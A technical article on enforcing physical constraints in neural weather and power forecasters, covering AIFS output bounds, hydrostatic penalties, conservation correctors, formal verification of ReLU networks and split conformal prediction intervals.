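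A floor at zero does not improve forecasts of heavy rain. AIFS Single still predicts more than 10 mm in a day too rarely, and ECMWF's traditional model scores better for these amounts. Moldovan and colleagues attribute this to training on squared error and to the coarser grid. Suppose 20 mm will fall on one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal chances. Forecasting 10 mm for both gives a total squared error of 200. Forecasting 20 mm for one cell and none for the other gives 0 if the choice is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. Training therefore favours two moderate forecasts over one heavy one. The model similarly predicts clear and fully overcast skies too rarely, even though its cloud cover is bounded at both ends.

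A forecast of positive rainfall can still be false. The first operational version of AIFS Single predicted rain day after day at certain fixed grid points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, sometimes under a cloudless sky. The daily amounts were usually 1 or 2 mm but sometimes 25 mm, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*. The model had linked soil moisture to rain in an unphysical way because soil moisture had too much weight in the training error. ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100 in version 1.1, and the false rain disappeared. Moldovan and colleagues date this correction to 27 August 2025, while ECMWF's list dates it to July. The list also mentions cases of rain without cloud. AIFS bounds convective rain by total rain and low cloud by total cloud, but has no bound that connects rain to cloud.

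Version 2 of AIFS Single replaced version 1.1 on 12 May 2026. The ensemble version of AIFS, which makes 50 slightly different forecasts and a control forecast, began using the same variable bounds as AIFS Single on the same day, according to ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026).

### A balance that is only approximately true

Rainfall is never negative, so a hard constraint costs nothing in accuracy. Hydrostatic balance, between the upward push of air pressure and the weight of the air, holds very closely but not exactly. Because warm air is less dense, the balance connects the temperature of a layer to its thickness:

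(T₁ + T₂) / 2 = g (Z₂ − Z₁) / (R_d ln(p₁/p₂)).

T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures at the bottom and top of the layer, adjusted slightly for moisture. Z₁ and Z₂ are the corresponding heights, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures. The constant g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R_d is the gas constant for dry air.

Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, tried to enforce this equation both ways in a small global weather model. Their hard version used completion, with the network predicting the heights and the lowest temperature, and the equation supplying the temperatures above, one level at a time. It failed because of numerical errors, to which the method is sensitive. If the predicted layer between 850 and 700 hPa is 10 m too thick, for example, the calculated temperature at its top is 3.5 °C too high. Because the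 equation fixes only the average of the temperatures at the top and bottom of each layer, the next level is then 3.5 °C too low and the one above that 3.5 °C too high, even without new errors.

The soft version penalises the difference r between the two sides of the equation, but hardly penalises small differences:

f(r) = (r/α)² / (1 + e^(1 − (r/α)²)).

The penalty is 0.08 when r is half of α, 0.5 when r equals α, and 9 when r is three times α. Subramaniam and colleagues set α from the imbalances in the training data. In the lowest layer, α was 0.21 °C for the strictest of their three versions and 1.21 °C for the most lenient.

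The tests covered two forecasts a week through 2017 and 2018. From about day 7, the penalised models predicted the heights of pressure levels better than the original model, and the strictest was generally the best. Its height error at 850 hPa reached 60 m about a day later than the original model's. Winds improved less, and temperature and humidity at 850 hPa hardly changed. Over a single step, however, the penalty made two of the height forecasts worse, so anyone comparing only one-step errors would have rejected the model that was better after a week.

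Subramaniam and colleagues tried only completion as a hard constraint, in a model with few vertical levels, so the study does not show that soft constraints are better in general. Projection would have spread the errors more evenly. But any hard version of this constraint would pull forecasts away from the records, because it would enforce an equation that the recorded weather doesn't satisfy when a model computes it from so few levels. For an approximate balance, a penalty with a tolerance makes more sense, but it can't support a certificate, because nothing prevents a large violation on a day unlike those in training.

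### Conserving mass, water and energy

The AIFS bounds do not make the model conserve mass or energy. Moldovan and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be small in forecasts of up to ten days but have not measured them. Climate simulations run for years, so their builders often add a corrector, a fixed calculation that adjusts each predicted state so that the global totals balance.

Sha and colleagues (2025) developed such schemes in CREDIT, a platform for learned weather models. In the form that Chapman and colleagues describe, one corrector adjusts surface pressure to conserve the mass of dry air, and another adjusts the atmosphere's energy. A third, which other researchers introduced for the ACE climate models, rescales rainfall to close the water budget. Sha and colleagues applied their mass and energy schemes during both training and forecasting, and reported less false drizzle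 and more stable long simulations. But their framework also removes negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues reduced drizzle with a floor at zero alone, and nobody has yet separated that effect from the effect of the conservation schemes.

A corrector also changes what the network learns. When the training error uses only corrected output, the raw total can drift unnoticed, as rainfall did in Chapman and colleagues' work. They later did four short training runs to find the cause. The correction grew only in the run that computed the error on corrected rainfall and had no penalty for imbalance, where it reached between 60 and 70%. Either computing the error on raw rainfall or adding the penalty was enough to prevent this growth.

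Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, measured how far a network comes to rely on its corrector. They continued training ACE2, a learned climate model, with the corrector on or off, then ran each version with it on and with it off. Rainfall was negative over 33% of the globe when the corrector was off in both training and forecasting, and nowhere when it was on in both. The table gives changes in rainfall error, averaged over three repetitions of the training.

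| Comparison | 24 hours | 72 hours | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector off in both forecasts: training with it instead of without it | +59.7% | +7.1% | −13.5% | −15.7% |
| Switching the corrector on, after training with it | −38.0% | −7.8% | +15.4% | +20.1% |
| Switching the corrector on, after training without it | −0.2% | −1.2% | −1.2% | −3.1% |

At 24 hours, the model trained with the corrector depends on it strongly and does much worse than the other model when both run without it. Zhang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that this gap would grow with the length of the forecast. For rainfall, it had instead reversed by day 10, with both models still running without the corrector, and they do not establish why. The model trained with the corrector still had larger errors in temperature and in the height of the 500 hPa level at day 10.

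Three repetitions are few, and the test months, all from 1940, were part of ACE2's original training data. The comparison is also flawed because the model "trained without" the corrector had first been trained with it. As Chapman and colleagues point out, ACE2's original training computed the error after correction. The model then trained for 2,400 more steps without the corrector but may still have depended on it.

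Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy, in nine repetitions, that kept the corrector but added a small penalty for errors in the raw rainfall. With the corrector off, the deficit of 4.9% at 72 hours became an advantage of 4.4%. The corrected forecast at 24 hours also improved, by 0.7%. An engineer can therefore keep the hard constraint and still train a network that forecasts well without it.

Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme dependence in a model of heat flow with 101 variables, whose sum must stay constant. The corrector subtracts the average from the predicted rates of change, so training with it leaves that average unconstrained. When they removed the corrector, the error was 27 times that of a network trained without one. Restoring it cut the error by 93%, while an equally large but meaningless correction increased the error by 3%. The dependence does no harm while the corrector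 is running, but anyone who replaces or disables it has to test the forecaster again.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A probabilistic forecast describes a range of possible outcomes, and a constraint can apply to every sample from that range or only to the average. Suppose the wind farm's forecast is a normal distribution with an average of 3 MW and a standard deviation of 5 MW. The average is within the bounds, but the forecast gives a 27% probability to negative output. Replacing each negative sample with 0 removes the impossible values but raises the average to 3.8 MW.

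For a linear balance, projection can apply to the whole distribution. If the three electricity shares have independent errors, each with variance 9, correcting only the averages makes the average total 100 but leaves the total of a single sample with a standard deviation of 5.2. Applying the formula to the variances as well reduces each share's variance to 6 and gives each pair of shares a covariance of −3. The variance of the total is then 3 × 6 − 6 × 3 = 0, so every sample sums to exactly 100.

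Utkarsh and colleagues build this step into training, constraining every sample. They compared it with a method that projects only the average, on four physics problems with a conservation law. Constraining every sample improved the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome, by 9% on one problem and by about 2% or less on two others. It made the score slightly worse on the fourth. The main reason to constrain every sample is therefore the guarantee that each one is physically possible, which a grid planner needs when feeding individual samples into another program.

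They also forecast five sets of related time series in which regional figures must add up to totals. All the constrained methods' forecasts added up exactly, but enforcing this true constraint did not always improve accuracy. The better of the two versions by Utkarsh and colleagues outperformed the same network without constraints on four of the five sets. On road traffic, it scored 55 against the unconstrained network's 40, where lower is better.

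The guarantee is weaker for more complicated limits. For curved constraints, the formula for the variances is only an approximation, so each sample needs its own projection. Utkarsh and colleagues tested an inequality limit that discouraged false oscillations. They imposed it as a penalty, and negative samples became less likely but did not disappear.

An ensemble such as the one AIFS now produces is a set of sampled forecasts, each of which stays within the bounds. Their average does too, because the bounds in the AIFS table are all linear. But an average can exceed a curved limit even when every member stays within it. The Betz limit is curved because it depends on the cube of the wind speed. At the invented wind farm, forecasts of 0.9 MW at 2 m/s and 60 MW at 8 m/s are both within the Betz limit, but their average, about 30 MW at 5 m/s, is twice what the limit allows.

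### Measuring the violations that remain

A model with some hard constraints can still break other physical laws, and ordinary error scores may not reveal it. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides nine measures of physical consistency. Three track the global totals of dry air, water and energy, three compare how wind energy is distributed over large and small scales, and three test relations between quantities, including geostrophic and hydrostatic balance. Kasteleyn and colleagues applied them to ten-day forecasts from five models, with one forecast for each day of 2020.

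Most of the measures compare a forecast with ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that most of these models were trained on. The aim is to match the imbalance in ERA5, because real winds are not perfectly balanced.

GraphCast, a purely learned model, lost 0.0031% of the atmosphere's dry air per day. That lowers the average surface pressure by about 3 Pa a day, which is negligible in a ten-day forecast but would add up in a climate simulation. The errors in water were larger. Relative to ERA5, GraphCast gained 0.18% of the atmosphere's water per day, while Pangu-Weather, another learned model, lost 0.27% and ECMWF's traditional model lost 0.10%.

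The largest violation was in FuXi, also a learned model. After ten days, the typical difference between its winds and the geostrophic wind was 29 m/s greater than in ERA5, which means its winds and pressures were no longer consistent. For GraphCast the excess was 2 m/s, but its forecasts lost detail. After 12 hours they retained at least half of the wind energy at scales down to 320 km, and after ten days only down to 1,127 km.

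NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with neural networks, kept its detail throughout and had the smallest drift in dry air, at 0.0001% per day. Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated that drift using surface pressure from ERA5, which makes the low figure less impressive. NeuralGCM costs about six times as much to train as a purely learned model.

Low hydrostatic imbalance can be a sign of a flawed forecast. All five models had less imbalance than ERA5 after ten days, and Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect that the learned ones achieved this by smoothing away real variation. Subramaniam and colleagues treat a similar result as a success: in their strictest model, the imbalance in the two lowest layers fell below 0.05 °C, compared with about 0.2 °C near the ground in ERA5 at full resolution. Both interpretations are possible because much of ERA5's imbalance comes from the way its makers combine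 observations and interpolate between levels. GraphCast's loss of fine detail supports the smoothing explanation, and testing the penalised model for the same loss would help to show whether the explanation applies to that model too.

The measures cover only quantities that the archive holds for these models, which do not include rainfall or evaporation. They therefore cannot show whether the water budget closes, whether rainfall is negative, or whether convective rainfall exceeds total rainfall. Finding out how often a model breaks those limits requires counting the violations directly, in both the raw output and the corrected forecast.

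## Proving that outputs stay in bounds for a whole region of inputs

A fixed range in the last layer holds by construction, but many useful limits depend on the inputs, such as the rule that the invented wind farm's forecast stays below 5 MW whenever the measured wind is below 3 m/s. To certify such a rule, a verifier has to prove that the trained network already obeys it. With f for the network, X for the region of inputs and S for the set of permitted outputs, the statement to prove is

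f(x) lies in S, for every x in X.

The rule covers only the readings, so a forecast based on a gauge stuck at 2 m/s during a gale would still satisfy it.

### Why samples cannot settle it

Suppose the engineers test a million random inputs from X and find no violation. If a share p of the region violated the rule, the chance of finding no violation would be (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in a million. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that violations are rare among random inputs, but not that there are none.

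A fault that is rare among random inputs can also be common in use. For example, a network might misbehave only when ten of its inputs are all in the top tenth of their ranges. Independent random draws would land there about once in 10 billion tries, so a million samples would almost certainly miss the fault, but a storm that pushes all ten readings up together would trigger it. Testing a regular grid of points is also impractical, because 65 inputs with only two values each make 3.7 × 10^19 combinations.

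Power engineers have the same difficulty with neural networks that classify a grid as secure (able to keep running safely) or insecure. Checking a few samples can make the network's boundary between the two look accurate while a mismatch with the true boundary goes undetected (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2022). More samples help, but they don't guarantee the network's output at the points between them.

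Better sampling finds violations sooner but can still miss them. SobolBox is one of thirteen tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of an annual contest between verifiers. It spreads samples evenly over the region, then starts from those with the most extreme outputs and searches for even higher and lower values. If the extremes it finds satisfy the specification, it reports that there is no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" because the true extremes may lie beyond those it found.

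Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a method sound if every property it establishes is true of the program. A method is incomplete if it can fail to prove a true property. A complete method always reaches the right answer eventually, but it may take too long to be practical. A certificate requires a sound method, but the method can be incomplete, since that only leaves some true statements unproved.

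### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Interval arithmetic follows the possible range of each quantity through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ also lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2.

The true maximum of y is 1, because one of the two hidden values is always zero and y is therefore the distance between x₁ and x₂. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although they can't both be 1 at once. h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ = 1 requires the opposite. The resulting bound, y ≤ 2, is sound but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, which is also true.

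Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the error. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

### Replacing each bend with two straight lines

Another way to tighten the bound is linear relaxation, which keeps track of how the hidden values depend on the inputs. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain a widely used version, CROWN. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The ReLU then lies between two straight lines:

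αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the toy network l = −1 and u = 1, so

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) / 2.

When the two are added, the inputs cancel and y ≤ 1. The relaxation proves the exact maximum without any splitting.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With slope α₁ for h₁ and α₂ for h₂, y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)(x₁ − x₂), which can be as low as −|α₁ − α₂|. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the true minimum, but slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. Standard CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb, while a refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the proof holds wherever the search stops.

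In a deep network, a CROWN program first runs interval arithmetic forwards to find which ReLUs can switch between zero and positive inside the region; the others are linear there. The program then works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's values with linear expressions in the layer before, until only the network's inputs remain. At each ReLU that can switch, it uses the upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient. To prove a limit that relates two outputs, such as convective rainfall not exceeding total rainfall, the program adds a final layer that computes the difference between them, then bounds that difference.

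Linear relaxation does not always give the tightest bound. Suppose the toy network instead outputs q = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − ½), where z = x₁ − x₂. This output rises from 0 at z = 0 to ½ at z = ½ and falls back to 0 at z = 1, so its true maximum is ½. Interval arithmetic proves q ≤ 1, and linear relaxation with the best slope, ¼, proves q ≤ ¾. To prove a tighter bound, the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

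### Branch and bound, and mixed-integer solving

Branch and bound combines a fast relaxation with splitting. The verifier bounds the whole problem, and if the bound is too loose, it picks a ReLU and makes two subproblems, one in which the ReLU's input is negative and one in which it is not. It repeats this on every unproved subproblem. For the output q, one split on the sign of z is enough. When z is negative, both ReLUs and q are 0. Otherwise, the first ReLU equals z, and a slope of ½ for the second cancels z and gives q ≤ ½.

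With k ReLUs that can switch, the worst case is 2^k subproblems, or about a billion for k = 30. Good verifiers avoid most of them, because a bound often becomes tight enough after a few splits. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* describes a method that splits on several ReLUs at once and goes back if it has split too far. This works because further splits rarely make the bound worse. On four of five image-recognition networks, at least 97% of the sequences of splits never worsened it, and on the fifth the figure was 72%. Over 500 problems, the method cut the average time by 17 to 30%, but the worst case is still exponential.

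Mixed-integer solving gives the whole problem to a general optimisation program. Each ReLU that can switch gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and the output h of the ReLU must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these conditions force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The solver looks for the largest y that satisfies all the conditions. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the highest permitted h would be u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from CROWN. Solvers typically start from this easier problem and then branch on the values of a, so the method is closely related to branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, uses mixed-integer solving only for smaller networks, and uses its relaxation to supply tight values of l and u.

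### What a proof costs

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete, so no known method does this quickly in every case.

The toy network shows why. With x₂ fixed at ½, its output is |x₁ − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x₁ is 0 or 1. A larger network can include one such pair of ReLUs for each input, so that their sum is largest only when every input is 0 or 1. A logical condition such as "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. With n variables and m conditions, the total output reaches n/2 + m only if some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n/2 + m could therefore also decide quickly whether a set of such conditions can all be satisfied.

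Many specifications for real forecasters are far easier to verify than the worst case. The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks indicate the sizes of network that researchers now try to verify.

| Benchmark | Task | Adjustable numbers | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Collins RUL | Maintenance | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| ml4acopf | Power systems | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
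| cGAN | Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

People proposed the networks on this list as challenges, so a network's size doesn't show that any tool has proved anything about it. Some properties of a network can also take far more computation to check than others. The number of inputs that vary is often a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. For example, the image generator has up to 68 million parameters, but its specifications let only five inputs change.

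None of these benchmarks is a weather model. A global grid with one-degree spacing has about 65,000 points, so humidity alone, at 13 levels in the two atmospheric states that AIFS Single takes as input, would be 1.7 million numbers. The largest number of varying inputs in the competition is 1.2 million. A proof for a weather model could let only a few inputs vary, as in the image generator, but it would then cover a very small part of the possible weather. The ReLU in AIFS Single guarantees limits such as non-negative rainfall for every input, with no extra computation.

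The specification language has been another obstacle. VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's format since its second year, could not express limits that involve arithmetic on several quantities or two runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can express both and also handles nonlinear operations. Engineers could use it to write down the wind farm's Betz limit, which depends on the cube of the wind speed. Not every tool supports the whole language yet, and several fell back on version 1.0 when they could not read a construct.

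### Bounds that widen over a rollout

A proof about a single step says little about a forecast that feeds on its own output. Consider a model of two quantities, a and b, that repeats the step

a′ = 0.6a − 0.6b, b′ = 0.6a + 0.6b.

Each step rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees about zero and brings it 15% closer, so every rollout shrinks toward zero. The bounds computed by interval arithmetic grow instead. If a and b both start between −1 and 1, the bounds are ±1.2 after one step, and each further step multiplies them by 1.2 again. After the 40 six-hour steps of a ten-day forecast, the true values lie within 0.0014 of zero, but the computed bounds are ±1,470.

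The bounds grow because interval arithmetic discards the relation between a and b after each step, replacing a rotated square with a larger upright one. Linear relaxation of all 40 steps together would keep the relation and would be exact for this example. But for a neural network, the verifier would have to treat 40 copies of the network as one network with 40 times as many ReLUs, and the relaxations would be looser in the later copies.

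A better method is to find a region X that one step maps into itself, meaning that f(x) lies in X for every x in X. A rollout that starts in X then never leaves it, however long it runs, so a proof about one step is enough. The shape of the region matters. In the example, any disc around zero works, but the square from −1 to 1 does not, because the step takes (1, −1) to (1.2, 0). For a real forecasting model, a suitable region may be hard to find, and it has to allow for outside influences such as the season.

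Sasaki et al. (2026) distinguish the VNN-COMP competition, which concentrates on what a network does in one pass, from their category of the ARCH-COMP competition, which covers systems that repeatedly feed results back through a network. The usual example of such a system is a network that steers a vehicle, but a forecast rollout has the same structure.

### Worst-case guarantees for power systems

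These proofs suit electricity grids because the neural networks used there are much smaller than weather models and their mistakes have physical consequences. The article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes two kinds of guarantee.

Some neural networks classify the state of a power grid as secure or insecure. To certify a region of inputs for such a network, a solver starts from a state that engineers know to be secure and finds the closest input at which the network's classification changes. Every input closer than that has the same classification, so the distance gives the size of the certified region. The solver has to prove that no closer change exists, because a search that only finds a change gives no guarantee about the inputs in between.

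The network is guaranteed to give the same answer throughout such a region, but that answer may be wrong. If the true security limit runs through the region, the network classifies some insecure states as secure. The procedure in the article therefore includes a physical calculation at the point where the network's answer changes. Engineers add any misclassified points to the training data and retrain the network.

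The other guarantee concerns networks that estimate how much each power plant should generate to meet a given demand, a problem known as optimal power flow. Conventional programs solve it reliably but slowly, and a network can be up to 1,000 times faster. Engineers might accept a network whose solutions exceed no limit by more than 1% and cost at most 1% more than the best solution. The worst possible violation may be larger than any found in a test set, so a verifier treats the size of the violation as the output and finds its maximum over the whole range of demands.

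In an invented example, a cheap plant serves demand d through a cable with a limit of 100 MW. A trained network sets the plant's output to

g = d − 0.9 ReLU(d − 98).

For demand between 80 and 120 MW, the output rises to 98 MW at d = 98 and then more slowly to 100.2 MW at d = 120. Test cases that stop at 115 MW show no violation. Splitting the range at d = 98 gives two straight lines and proves that the cable is never overloaded by more than 0.2 MW in this range, which is within the 1% tolerance. The proof covers demand only up to 120 MW, and at 150 MW the same formula would overload the cable by 3.2%.

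Realistic power-system problems are demanding to verify. The power-system benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, ml4acopf, has 69 problems on nine networks, with an average time limit of 10 minutes per problem. The networks contain trigonometric and sigmoid functions as well as ReLUs. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input, but a sine stays curved however many times the verifier splits its input range, so the relaxation never becomes exact.

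### When the proof and the program differ

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Urban and Miné accept verifiers that are sound only for real-number arithmetic, provided that their developers state this limitation. LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of their tool Luna hold only up to rounding, and that the same is true of existing state-of-the-art verifiers. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, is an exception according to its developers, who claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

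The discrepancy between exact and computed results is usually tiny. In single precision, the usual format for networks, neighbouring numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, and the difference between 100 and 100.00001 MW does not matter in a wind farm forecast. But large intermediate values can make the discrepancy serious. For example, the formula (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 equals x, but single precision cannot represent odd whole numbers above 16,777,216, so the computed result is 0 for every x between 0 and 1. A proof that the formula's output is at least ½ whenever x is at least ½ would therefore not hold for the program.

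Rounding also makes it hard to tell which verifier is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the specification, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another presented an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly, and ran it through one fixed version of a standard program. A tool keeps its points if the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details. An engineer can avoid most of these cases by proving a stricter limit than necessary, such as 4.9 MW instead of 5 MW.

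Ordinary programming mistakes are a greater danger. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies image classifiers. The program uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L. In the toy network the layers stretch by at most 2 and 1.41, so L = 2.83. The corners of the square are 0.71 from its centre, where y = 0, so y ≤ 2 throughout the square. This bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic, but it takes little compute, and L only has to be computed once.

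Tobler and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the numbers in one layer while doubling those in the next. These changes cancel, so the classifier's outputs stayed the same. But a bug made the certifier compute a far smaller L, and it certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and safe from changes up to a certain size. For 8,682 of the images certified as safe, they found a change within that size that altered the answer. They also found that the certifier accepted any output whose components were all equal, and that rounding could reduce L to zero.

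Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and proving that the code does what the mathematics requires. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it doesn't round. They caution that some floating-point issues remain. One apparent gap is that the proof also describes the classifier in exact arithmetic, while a deployed classifier normally rounds.

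Few verifiers have such a proof behind them. The runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, vibecheck, was produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The competition subtracts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, so a high placing is some evidence of reliability, but that evidence still comes from testing, which formal verification is supposed to improve on. Anyone relying on a certificate can at least run a second, independently written verifier on the same statement.

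### GeoCert's claim of certified forecasting

*GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a forecaster that produces a certificate with every forecast, using almost no extra computation. The paper describes this as "formally verified inference" and claims "certified validity across all test sequences", but its own definitions and results contradict the claim.

They define a certified model much as a verifier would, as one with no violation for any change of the input up to a given size. However, the program checks each forecast alone, without testing neighbouring inputs. A forecast is certified if its total violation score is below 0.1 and the distance between the model's internal path and the region it treats as valid is below 0.02. The certification rate is the share of forecasts that pass.

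For forecasts of electricity use 96 hours ahead, the certification rate is 0.924. This is the same as the reported rate of hard-constraint satisfaction, the share of forecasts whose violation score is within the tolerance. So 7.6% of the test forecasts fail, and the model falls just short of the 0.93 that Zhang and colleagues require to call a model empirically valid. The rate is 0.829 at 192 hours and varies widely on the other data.

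| Data | Certification rate, shortest forecasts | Average over four forecast lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.249 | 0.503 |
| Solar power | 0.802 | 0.593 |
| Weather | 0.724 | 0.691 |
| Road traffic | 1.000 | 0.960 |

Three-quarters of the shortest exchange-rate forecasts have no certificate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results for solar power to constraints that fit the physical behaviour poorly.

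The constraints are a larger problem than the rates. None of the eight is a physical bound, such as solar power not being negative. Five compare the forecast with typical behaviour, such as how smoothly it continues from the last observation, and take their thresholds from percentiles of the training data. These are distributional bounds, which a real storm could break. The other three measure how closely the forecast matches the actual outcome, which is unknown when the forecast is issued, so they can only evaluate past forecasts.

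The tolerance is also loose, because it applies to a weighted sum. The constraint on the forecast's variance has a weight of 0.08, so a forecast that satisfies the other seven constraints can exceed the permitted ratio of variances by a factor of nearly 3.5 and still pass.

Zhang and colleagues offer a soundness theorem, but its proof assumes, without showing, that the forecast falls within a small tolerance of the target. Their robustness experiments add random noise to the data, which tests only a sample of the neighbouring inputs. They compare GeoCert's 0.2 milliseconds per certificate with slower solvers, but those solvers bound the output for every input in a region, which GeoCert does not. GeoCert's check is not a proof about the forecaster, but it might still be useful for flagging odd forecasts if it left out the three constraints that require knowing the outcome.

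### A larger region or a tighter bound

Verifiers can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. For example, a verifier can divide the toy network's input square into four equal squares. In the two squares where x₁ and x₂ are both in the lower half or both in the upper half of their range, they differ by at most ½, so interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≤ ½ and h₂ ≤ ½. In the other two squares, one hidden value is always zero and the other is at most 1. Interval arithmetic now proves y ≤ 1 for each smaller square, and therefore for the whole square, compared with y ≤ 2 without splitting.

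Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with two inputs, or with five, as in ACAS Xu. Halving the range of each of 65 inputs would make 3.7 × 10^19 boxes, so verifiers for larger problems mostly split on ReLUs instead. If computing time runs out, the engineer has to accept a looser bound or a smaller region.

Suppose a verifier can prove only that the invented wind farm's forecast stays below 9 MW when the measured wind is below 3 m/s. If the relaxation is loose, splitting the region further will lower the bound. But if the network outputs 7 MW for some input in the region, no amount of computing will prove a 5 MW bound. The engineers then have to retrain the network or leave that part of the region out of the guarantee.

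Suppose the operators restrict the region to winds below 2 m/s and obtain a bound of 4 MW. The software must then check each input as it arrives, because the proof covers only inputs in that region. If the wind is below 3 m/s for 1,500 hours a year and below 2 m/s for 600 of them, the operators can use the 9 MW bound for all 1,500 hours, or use the 4 MW bound for those 600 and the 9 MW bound for the other 900.

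## Attaching forecast intervals with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to put an interval around each new forecast, so that a chosen share of the intervals contain the outcome. The intervals indicate how close the forecast is likely to be to what the wind farm generates, which a proof that the forecast stays below 5 MW in light wind does not show. The method needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it also works for networks too large for any verifier.

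### From past errors to an interval

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, engineers set aside n past cases before training. Errors on the training cases would be too small, because the fit has already adjusted to them. For a held-out case with outcome yᵢ and forecast ŷᵢ, the error is

eᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|.

Let 1 − α be the interval coverage the engineers want, so that α = 0.1 for 90%. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where

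k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the k-th error is q, the interval for a new forecast ŷ runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 held-out hours, a 90% interval uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 9 MW, a forecast of 62 MW gets the interval 53 to 71 MW. A 99% interval uses the 99th, which is the largest. For 99.5%, the formula gives k = 100, but there are only 99 errors. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) defines q as infinite in such cases. This is reasonable because 99 hours contain too little information about errors that occur once in 200 hours. A finite interval requires at least 1/α − 1 held-out hours, or 199 for 99.5%.

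### Exchangeability

The guarantee comes from ranking the new error, which is still unknown, among the 99 old ones. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome falls inside the 90% interval exactly when the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100.

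In general, if no two errors are equal, the probability is k/(n + 1). It is therefore at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives this two-sided guarantee. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the forecaster, but a bad forecaster has large errors and so gets wide intervals. Some detectors use conformal p-values, which come from applying the same ranking to a score for how unusual an input is.

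The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 hours that the engineers might have held out. For any one set, the long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. If they hold out 999 hours, the difference is typically about 1 point.

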